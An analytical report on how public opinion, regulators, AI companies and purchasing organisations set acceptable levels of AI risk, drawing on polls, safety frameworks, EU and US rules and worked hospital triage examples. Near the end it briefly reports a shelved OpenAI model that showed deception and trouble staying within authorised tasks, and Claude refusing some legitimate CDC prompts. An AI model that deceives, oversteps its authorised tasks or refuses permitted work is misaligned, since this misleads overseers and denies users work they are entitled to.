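Most polls give no probabilities, only an overall verdict, which depends heavily on the poll. Xinhua reports that 65 percent of Australians told the Lowy Institute, a think tank, in late 2026 that AI's potential risks outweigh its potential benefits, up from 64 percent in March and 52 percent in 2024. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), a poll from an Australian foundation that argues for enforceable AI rules, 46 percent said that the risks outweigh the benefits. Minderoo's poll was conducted in January, only two months before the March figure, so the 18-point gap is more likely to come from differences in the wording, answer options or samples than from a change in public opinion.

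In an October 2025 Roy Morgan poll, 65 percent of Australians said AI creates more problems than it solves. The most common reasons were that AI weakens critical thinking and creativity (20 percent) and that it makes mistakes (19 percent). These harms are frequent but fairly mild, so someone who dislikes AI because of them might still prefer a system that fails rarely but badly to one that fails often but mildly.

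*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, a German study by Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), looked more closely at what underlies such views. The researchers gave 488 people a story about a tenant and a landlord who each ask an AI tool for legal advice. They can't agree, so they go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, once for legal advice and once for mediation. The researchers called this rating "risk acceptance".

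Participants' overall verdicts averaged 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, just on the favourable side of the midpoint. The verdicts were nearly identical even though the EU AI Act puts mediation in its high-risk category and advice in a much lighter one. Participants' concerns about the two uses differed somewhat. AI errors were the most common concern for both, but the lack of a human element came second for mediation and third for advice.

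The best predictor of acceptance was whether people found AI's recommendations trustworthy, fair and unbiased. Someone who trusts AI's recommendations will expect fewer bad outcomes, so this predictor seems to reflect a belief about the system more than a willingness to take risks. Older people, people further to the right politically and people with a medium level of education were also somewhat more accepting of AI advice. Highly educated people were more accepting of AI mediation. How often people used generative AI and how much they thought they knew about it made no significant difference.

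Together, the predictors explained only about 11 percent of the variation in people's answers. Risk attitudes could account for some of the rest, as could other values, differences in how people imagined the case, and noise. Kieslich and colleagues did not include a general measure of risk attitude among their predictors, but a similar survey could easily add Dohmen and colleagues' question about general willingness to take risks. If answers to that question predicted acceptance among people who thought AI equally likely to make errors and saw the same benefits, there would be much stronger evidence that risk attitude affects acceptance.

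### How much the alternative matters

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) shows how much the answers depend on the alternative a poll offers. One of the options was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
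| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban drops by 42 points when the alternative changes. Voters can be consistent and still answer this way, because someone who likes standards best and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban. But a journalist could report that most Americans want to stop AI if they saw only the first row, or that few do if they saw only the second.

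In SARA, the 80 percent support for a ten-year delay has the same weakness. Many respondents might have preferred safety standards that cut the risk to 1 percent without a delay, if they had been offered that option. Their answers show that they prefer the delay to a 5 percent risk, but not how much risk they would accept if they had more options.

Support for government oversight in the American poll ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions. The questions were about different policies, so wording alone may not explain the range. To measure a framing effect, researchers would have to describe the same policy differently to each half of the sample, for example as leaving "a 5 percent chance of catastrophe" or "a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe." A person whose choice changes with the description has no single level of accepted risk that a regulator could adopt.

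A guaranteed off switch on the most powerful AI systems had the most support, with 86 percent agreeing and 6 percent disagreeing. As with airline safety, the question didn't mention a price. It would be more informative to ask whether people want an off switch that makes every AI system 10 percent more expensive, or one that fails 1 percent of the time.

### Risk to society and risk to oneself

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 American adults how risky AI will be for society, for the average American and for themselves. On a five-point scale, 48.6 percent chose one of the two highest ratings for society, 34.7 percent for the average American and 24.1 percent for themselves (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). The figure for society was 40.3 percent when the question was about generative AI, such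 as chatbots and image generators.

People may underestimate the danger to themselves, or they may believe that AI will harm institutions or a minority of people while leaving most individuals unharmed. The triage example had a similar gap, since the variable system was safer for each patient but could produce a much worse total. Someone answering as a patient may choose a different system from someone answering as a citizen, even if they have the same risk attitude, because they are judging different outcomes.

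Respondents who vote for a delay are also choosing for everyone else. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis found that people are not consistently more cautious or bolder when they choose for others, so researchers can't adjust these votes by a fixed amount to find what risks respondents would accept for themselves. For the same reason, what executives and officials would accept on the public's behalf is weak evidence of what the public would accept for itself.

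People can only weigh the risks they know about. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios in which an invented chatbot called Waso fails. Eight experts had checked which kinds of failure each scenario illustrated. Participants were widely aware of failures that users can see, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of problems that start earlier, such as how developers collect and use data. People who seem unconcerned about these hidden problems may therefore be unaware of them rather than willing to accept them. Faults in data or design can also affect every copy of a system, so the public may know least about some of the failures most likely to be correlated.

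### Which groups differ?

The two American surveys allow a rough comparison of how worried different groups are. The AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks. The Wisconsin figures show the share of people who gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society.

| Group | More concerned than excited (AI Policy Institute) | High risk for society (Eom and colleagues) |
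| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 65% | 51.0% |
| Men | 47% | 45.1% |
| Youngest adults | 41% (ages 18–34) | 57.4% (ages 18–25) |
| Aged 65 and over | 73% | 44.1% |
| Democrats | 61% | 48.7% |
| Republicans | 52% | 47.0% |

Women are more worried than men in both surveys, though the gap is three times as large in one as in the other. Democrats and Republicans rate the risk almost the same, and in the AI Policy Institute's poll they differ by only two to six points on the main safety measures. These findings are fairly solid evidence of how concerned people are.

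Older people are the most concerned in one survey, but the youngest adults see the most risk in the other. This may be because the first question asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while the second asks only about risk. A young person who expects AI to be both dangerous and exciting would give a high risk rating without counting as more concerned than excited. The samples also differ, with likely voters in one survey and all adults in the other. Neither poll establishes whether older people are more or less risk-averse about AI than younger people.

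The evidence about users and non-users is also mixed. A late-2025 survey by the Australian National University, in partnership with Google, found more concern among groups that use generative AI less. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, while people who knew more about it saw greater risks. Kieslich and colleagues cite a study in which better-informed people instead underestimated the risks. In their own data, they found no significant effect of use or knowledge.

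Even a clear difference between users and non-users would be hard to interpret, because using AI might make people less worried, or people who expect more from it might be more likely to try it. People may also use AI without accepting its risks, because their employer or bank has adopted it and they have little choice. According to HCAMag's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*, a 2025 study by KPMG and Melbourne Business School found that half of Australians use AI regularly but only 36 percent are willing to trust it.

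### Do experts accept more risk than the public?

Surveys of experts mostly measure how likely they think disasters are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons over several rounds and can change their ratings after reading one another's reasons. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance each of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies take no new measures. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5 percent. With practical safety measures in place, the average for five risks still exceeded 10 percent.

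In the expert study, catastrophe includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, as well as more than a million deaths or comparable damage to institutions. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person on Earth. Many of the Australians who refused a 1 percent risk of disaster would presumably accept a 10 percent risk of losing $12 to solve climate change. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show that experts expect far more danger than the public will tolerate.

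These probability estimates don't show how much risk the experts would accept. One expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and think the benefits are worth it, while another puts it at 1 percent and wants to stop. A Delphi study would be well suited to measuring this, because it has already brought the experts' probabilities closer together. In an extra round, the researchers could ask every expert to assume the panel's average probability and say whether they would go ahead. If the experts really adopted that average, any remaining disagreement would come from something other than their probabilities, such as different values or interests.

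The experts broadly agreed that users and the general public are the most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governance bodies bear the most responsibility for reducing them. Because most of the harm would fall on users, a developer may accept a risk that they would refuse.

### What do companies accept?

Noetel reports that AI researchers and company chief executives put the chance of catastrophe at between 2 and 25 percent. Since their companies keep building AI, the executives might seem much more willing to accept risk than the public.

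An AI company executive's decision to keep building doesn't prove that she is willing to accept a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose she believes that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if her company stops, because its rivals will carry on, and 10.1 percent if it continues. By her estimate, continuing adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. If she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals, she may believe that continuing makes everyone safer. In that case, even a very risk-averse executive could keep building. She also stands to earn a great deal if things go well, which gives her a motive to accept these beliefs.

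The evidence about organisations that buy and deploy AI is thinner. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covers 418 people responsible for developing and deploying AI in their organisations. It scores their practices against the ten guardrails of Australia's voluntary AI safety standard. The scores don't measure how much risk remains. A hospital with excellent safeguards would score higher than an accounting firm with hardly any, but it could easily be accepting more risk if it uses AI to choose treatments and the firm uses it only to tidy up meeting notes.

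Researchers could usefully ask deployers what the largest failure they would tolerate is, how often they would tolerate it and what they would pay to prevent it. They would then have to ask patients or customers the same questions. Without that comparison, we can only guess that companies are more willing to take risks than the public, even though their interests clearly differ.

### An experiment that would isolate risk attitude

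To measure risk attitude itself, researchers need to fix the probabilities and outcomes, and rule out the possibility that people just consider large numbers of harms disproportionately bad. They could do this by adapting the choices that Allais published, asking participants to choose between systems 1 and 2 in the table below, and then between systems 3 and 4. The entries are the numbers of serious harms in a hospital network in a year.

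| System | 5 years in 10 | 4 years in 10 | 1 year in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

The two pairs differ only in the first column, which is the same for both options in a pair, as in Allais's gambles. Someone who maximises expected utility must therefore pick either systems 1 and 3 or systems 2 and 4, however bad they consider 22 harms compared with 10, unless the options are tied. A risk-neutral person who counts every harm equally picks 2 and 4, which have the lower averages.

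A person who counts harms equally and has a k of 2 chooses differently. Buchak's formula gives system 1 a score of −10 and system 2 a score of −10.68, so this person chooses system 1, with its guaranteed 10 harms. Neither system in the second pair guarantees so few harms. System 3 scores −19 and system 4 scores −18.48, so this person chooses system 4. Choosing both 1 and 4 is evidence of risk aversion, because different values can't explain that combination.

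If people count harms equally, only those with a k between about 1.75 and 2.7 would choose systems 1 and 4, so the researchers would need several versions of the test with different numbers. People who guess would pick systems 2 and 3 as often as 1 and 4, so the number who choose 1 and 4 would be more convincing if it were compared with the number who choose 2 and 3. All the probabilities are at least 10 percent, which avoids some of the confusion about very small ones. Participants should also see simulated records of each system over many years, and then say how often they expect the bad year to happen, in case they don't believe the stated odds.

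Researchers could then give the same choices to software developers, hospital managers, nurses, patients and regulators. They could randomly assign some participants to choose for their own hospital and others for one in another city, which would separate the effect of a person's profession from the effect of choosing for strangers. To give the choices real consequences, they could draw a year at random and reduce a donation to a patients' charity by a fixed amount for each harm in that year. Everyone would face the same consequences, so a manager would have no financial reason to answer differently from a patient.

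Such an experiment could show whether hospital managers are more willing than patients to risk 22 harms in a year. It would be much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because people who became more cautious when the stakes rose from a few dollars to a few hundred might or might not become even more cautious when the stakes are a million deaths.

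## Whose risk attitude is written into safety standards and release rules?

Regulators and standards bodies can't wait for someone to measure how cautious patients are. They are already writing rules about which AI systems companies may sell, and each rule has to set some trade-off between frequent mild failures and rare severe ones. The choice of tests and error limits can favour a cautious buyer or a bold one, though the people who write the rules may not realise it.

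### How a value judgment gets into a technical rule

Suppose a regulator is writing a standard for the two triage systems. The steady one causes 10 serious harms every year, and the variable one causes 2, or 60 in the one year in ten that goes badly. Nurses working without software would cause 12. The regulator considers four rules:

| Rule | Steady system | Variable system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 8 serious harms a year on average | Fails | Passes |
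| At most a 5 percent chance of more than 50 serious harms in a year | Passes | Fails |
| Fewer serious harms on average than nurses alone | Passes | Passes |
| The same, assuming the highest plausible chance of a bad year | Passes | Fails |

All four rules sound reasonable, and an engineer could apply any of them without mentioning risk attitudes. The regulator makes its value judgments earlier, when it decides what to put in the rule.

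One judgment rule writers make is which harms to count. Some rules for advanced AI count only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. One faulty update to the variable system could break such a rule, but the steady system could harm ten patients a year for a century without ever breaking it, because it harms them one at a time.

The regulator also has to set the acceptable level. A limit on average harm is risk-neutral, so it allows the variable system. A limit on the chance of a very bad year reflects more caution about disasters but doesn't restrict harm below that threshold, so a product that caused 49 serious harms every year would pass the second rule in the table.

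The result also depends on what the regulator compares the systems with. Both do better than nurses alone. If the regulator instead required each product to match the best one on sale, the steady system would fail, since it causes more harm on average than the variable one. If the regulator compared both with error-free care, neither would pass, and the hospital would keep relying on nurses alone, who cause more harm than either product. The UK's standard for automated vehicles uses a careful and competent human driver as the comparison.

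A safety margin can determine which system is deployed with even less discussion. If the regulator assumes an 18 percent chance of a bad year, the top of the range considered earlier, the variable system averages 12.44 harms and fails the comparison with nurses. At 17 percent it averages 11.86 and passes. An engineer who chooses between these figures is deciding which product patients get, though the engineer may think of the choice as good statistical practice.

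### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof can matter more than the limit. Suppose the rule allows at most a 5 percent chance of a bad year, and proof means 95 percent confidence. If the developer must prove before release that its product meets the limit, it needs 59 years of hospital records without a bad year. A product exactly at the limit would have such a record about 5 percent of the time. If the regulator must prove that a product already on sale breaks the limit, it needs at least seven bad years out of 59. With one to six bad years in 59, neither side can prove its case, so the product can be sold only if the burden of proof is on the regulator.

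The variable system's chance of a bad year is twice the limit, but even with 59 years of records, the regulator would have about a 62 percent chance of failing to prove that the system breaks the limit. Watching 59 hospital networks for one year would provide the same evidence only if their bad years were independent.

Medicines regulators require manufacturers to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. A draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would put the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in the US Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury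 to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would check the models and report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result. Critics compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, which could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome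 audits. If he is right, the government would have to prove danger with evidence from evaluators who have a reason not to look hard for it.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

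A court that considers only the harm of blocking a safe model cannot find the right threshold for blocking a model. The threshold formula for a clinical alarm, F / (F + M), shows why. F is the harm of blocking a safe model, and M is the harm of leaving a dangerous one in use. If the court waits until danger is more likely than not, it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If leaving a dangerous model in use is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one, a 1 percent probability of danger is enough to justify blocking it.

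*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and compared it to the urgent orders courts can already issue over workplace or chemical dangers. He also said that Anthropic would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

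Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, rejects the comparison because a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order without first hearing the employer. Mowshowitz would let the government take a model down before arguing the case in court.

The two sides may not differ much in their risk attitudes. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of government abuse seriously, and Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government has already targeted. Someone who thinks officials will probably misuse the power could want a high bar even if they are very cautious about AI. But Anthropic would also be one of the companies the government could stop, so it has an obvious interest in a high bar.

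### Article 9 and the missing European standards

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including triage software. It requires developers to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which is current to July 2026. The law doesn't specify who makes this judgment or how much risk is acceptable. The developer bears the burden of proof, but in practice it usually also decides whether it has met that burden, because it runs the risk management process and, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, declares that its own product complies.

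Requiring developers to judge each hazard separately offers some protection against rare disasters. A developer of the variable system can't just point to the system's low average harm, because the developer must also find the risk of a faulty update acceptable. But a risk-neutral developer and a cautious one could reach opposite conclusions about the same hazard, and both could comply.

Article 9 is more specific about how to reduce risks than about when to stop reducing them. Developers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", add safeguards against those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, but Article 9 doesn't set the thresholds. It covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that the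 developer can reduce through design or information. A shortage of intensive care beds could make a 60-harm year much worse, but it would fall outside the developer's duty.

Article 9 requires developers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't require them to consult these groups. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, recommends involving experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant".

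At the Commission's request, two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that are supposed to make these duties more precise. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally recognised, its product is presumed to comply with the law. This gives the committees that write the standards a good deal of influence. Their members are experts from national standards bodies, and many work for companies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, and national bodies collect public comments on drafts, but few patients have the time or technical knowledge to comment.

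The standards are late. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, citing the missing standards as one reason. The rules for the listed uses, including emergency triage, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

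The delay also affects which products will have to meet the standard. If a developer sells one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital could therefore find two similar products on sale in 2028, only one of which has gone through an Article 9 assessment.

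Even a finished standard may not define how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level. If the European AI standard takes the same approach, developers will have a clearer procedure but will still decide how cautious to be. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance to keep the Act's safeguards effective as the technology changes.

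### What NIST and ISO leave to the organisation

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to determine and document their own risk tolerance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the framework gives little guidance on how to do this. NIST recognises that communities and policymakers can influence what risk is acceptable, and it recommends collecting feedback from people outside the team that built the system. But the organisation decides what to do with that feedback. A developer and a hospital could both follow the framework and choose tolerances that differ by a factor of a hundred.

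ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), an international guide to managing AI risks, takes a similar approach. It builds on ISO's general guide to risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and tells an organisation to specify how much risk it may take in pursuing its objectives. Under this definition, the risk depends on whose objectives are considered. For the developer whose contract capped compensation at ten harms a year, the variable system is never the greater financial risk. The guide recommends consulting people inside and outside the organisation, which might bring the other fifty patients to the developer's attention, but it does not give those patients a vote in the decision.

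This is also why Europe can't simply adopt ISO/IEC 23894 to spell out what Article 9 requires. The Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, and a company can manage risks to its own objectives well while leaving the risks to people high.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, pose a further problem because nobody has accident records for the disasters their developers worry about most. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to decide when such a model is too dangerous. A risk threshold expresses risk tolerance in numbers by limiting the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back release.

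Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

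A risk threshold that multiplies probability by severity is risk-neutral, but a threshold can also be cautious. Dutch guidance on hazardous industrial sites, for example, requires an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times less likely. It allows an accident that kills at least 10 people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills at least 100 people only once in 10 million years. This may reflect pure risk aversion, or a belief that large accidents do extra damage to society.

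Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model enables a biological attack. Experts think 20 groups a year might attempt one. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model, and a 1 in 10,000 chance with a model that can correct mistakes in laboratory work. Such a model would add about 0.18 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, 18 times the developer's limit.

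The ability to correct laboratory mistakes then becomes a capability threshold, and any model that has it needs safeguards that remove at least 94.4 percent of the added risk. If the developer would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance instead, removing 44.4 percent would be enough. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the tolerance. A company that publishes only its capability thresholds and safeguards has still chosen a tolerance, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

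The main objection to risk thresholds is that estimates like those in the example are very unreliable. A company could also choose assumptions that bring the estimated risk below the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore think thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Whoever sets the thresholds also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how to deal with uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to do this.

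So far, lawmakers have mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories define their own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as measurable levels of capability. They must justify these criteria, include a safety margin and hold back if the risk is unacceptable. They must also send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Many companies, academics and civil society groups commented on drafts of the Code, but the Code doesn't require signatories to consult the public about their own criteria. The Digital Omnibus points out that codes of practice have limited legal effect and don't carry the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do.

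California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe but doesn't set an acceptable probability of one, and developers don't have to ask the public what probability it would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that fines can reach $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to block 95 percent of dangerous requests.

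Anthropic's draft bill takes its definition of a catastrophe from California's SB 53. In that law, the figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries helps determine which dangers companies must plan for and disclose. In the draft bill, it would determine when the government may stop a model, so a model about to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold. Cimino defended the figures as existing standards but said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz describes them as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want lower thresholds, and the industry, which wants higher ones.

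### How much risk do AI companies say they will accept?

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI examined the safety frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one as promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

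The companies scored especially poorly on defining a risk tolerance. Meta came first with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. Several companies describe the outcomes they want to prevent, and some include numbers, but none says what probability of those outcomes it would accept. The table compares two companies' definitions of severe harm with California's.

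| Source | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Highest acceptable probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

OpenAI's figure for damage is at least a hundred times California's, but a company's willingness to take risks also depends on the probability of harm it accepts. OpenAI might accept a one in a million chance of severe harm while another company accepts 1 percent. Nobody outside the companies can compare them without knowing these probabilities. Google DeepMind's framework is even vaguer, because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms and sets no acceptance criteria for models that pursue goals their developers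 did not intend.

One criterion was whether companies expressed their risk tolerance as the product of severity and probability, and none did. Taken literally, this criterion rewards risk neutrality. A company that adopted something like the Dutch rule would be just as clear about its tolerance and more cautious about large disasters.

None of the 12 frameworks describes a process for setting a risk tolerance or mentions consulting the public about it. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for mentioning research and information from industry forums, but these are hardly a substitute for asking the people at risk. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a company may have consulted people without saying so there. If it did, outsiders can't see what those people said or whether the company listened.

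Some companies also measure risk against what their competitors are doing. OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's that Stelling and colleagues assessed both contained such clauses. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. Meta's commitment to stop development applies only to models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

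In the biological example, suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that can correct laboratory mistakes, and all 20 groups can use it. Each group's chance of success is already 1 in 10,000, so a second model with the same ability would not raise it. Under such a clause, the second developer could remove its safeguards and stay within its limit, even though the yearly chance of an attack is now about 0.2 percent, 20 times that limit. The clause can be defended on the grounds that safeguards on the second model would not stop any of these groups and might get in the way of honest scientists. But if the rival later fixed its model, the groups could still use the unprotected second one. Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses like these could weaken standards across the industry over time.

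Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the assessment, so its scores may no longer apply. Some earlier revisions of companies' policies had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. For example, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. When the study was written, six companies that had made the Seoul promise, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made the promise.

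### How much discretion do developers need?

Developers have good reasons to want flexibility. They know their models best, and they often see test results months before anyone else. New attacks can make a safeguard useless, and a rule written for last year's models may require an expensive measure that no longer helps. Koessler and colleagues also warn against locking in safety measures too early. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, and suggest that outside audits could hold companies to account even without firm public commitments.

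A developer's expertise is mostly in how likely a model is to fail and which safeguards work, not in how much danger a bystander should have to accept. A company could stay free to choose its safeguards and still publish the largest risk it is willing to impose, with its reasons. It would lose little useful flexibility, though critics and courts could hold it to that number.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, illustrates how much currently depends on the developer. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A company's own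 standards can stop a major release, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. A less cautious company with the same results could have gone ahead. The decision is also not clear evidence of risk aversion, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product.

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, but gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic had acted cautiously before outsiders could establish how large the danger was. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards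 that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The restricted release probably made misuse less likely, but it also meant Anthropic chose who would get protection first. A hospital outside the programme could not use Mythos to find flaws in its systems, but it would still have been exposed if the model had leaked. Whether that hospital would have preferred an earlier public release depends on its risk attitude and on how well it could have used the model to defend itself.

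## Whose risk attitude decides when an organisation buys an AI system?

Developers decide which AI systems to sell, but a hospital or ministry can turn a product down or buy it only on certain conditions. It writes a specification, scores the bids, signs a contract, tests the product on delivery and later decides whether to renew. Its choices at each step can favour a product that fails often and mildly or one that fails rarely and badly, even if it never discusses risk attitudes.

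### What the specification leaves out

The specification determines which failures bidders have to disclose. If the hospital network asks for each product's accuracy on 2,000 past cases, it will learn a lot about everyday errors but nothing about the faulty update that gives the variable system a year with 60 harms. To compare the two systems' exposure to faulty updates, it would have to ask how the developers test updates and how quickly they can withdraw one.

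A buyer that takes a standard product also accepts the level of caution its developer chose. Refusing a request can make sense when the user is an anonymous member of the public but be a failure when the user is a public health agency. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

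### Two bids and two winners

Suppose two more developers, Alder and Birch, offer the network triage software at the same price. The table shows the share of urgent cases that each product ranks correctly.

| Bid | English speakers (90% of patients) | Patients who need an interpreter (10%) | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 96% | 78% | 94.2% |
| Birch | 93% | 93% | 93% |

If the network scores bids on average accuracy, Alder wins. If it gives 80 percent of the marks for average accuracy and 20 percent for accuracy in the worst-served group, Birch wins by 93 to 91. Birch wins whenever accuracy in that group counts for more than about 7.4 percent of the marks. A network that required at least 85 percent accuracy in every group would reject Alder.

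Scoring on the average is risk-neutral about errors, because each error lowers a bid's score by the same amount whichever group it affects. Giving marks for results in the worst-served group works like risk aversion, since it puts extra weight on the worst figure, but the reason for doing so may be fairness. A patient who cared only about her own safety and didn't know which group she would be in would choose Alder however cautious she was, because Alder misranks 5.8 percent of all urgent cases and Birch 7 percent.

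Risk aversion matters more if the mix of patients could change. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that half of next year's patients will need an interpreter, which would cut Alder's overall accuracy to 87 percent. Its expected accuracy is then about 93.5 percent, so a risk-neutral network still picks Alder. With a k of 2, Alder scores about 92.8, so the network picks Birch.

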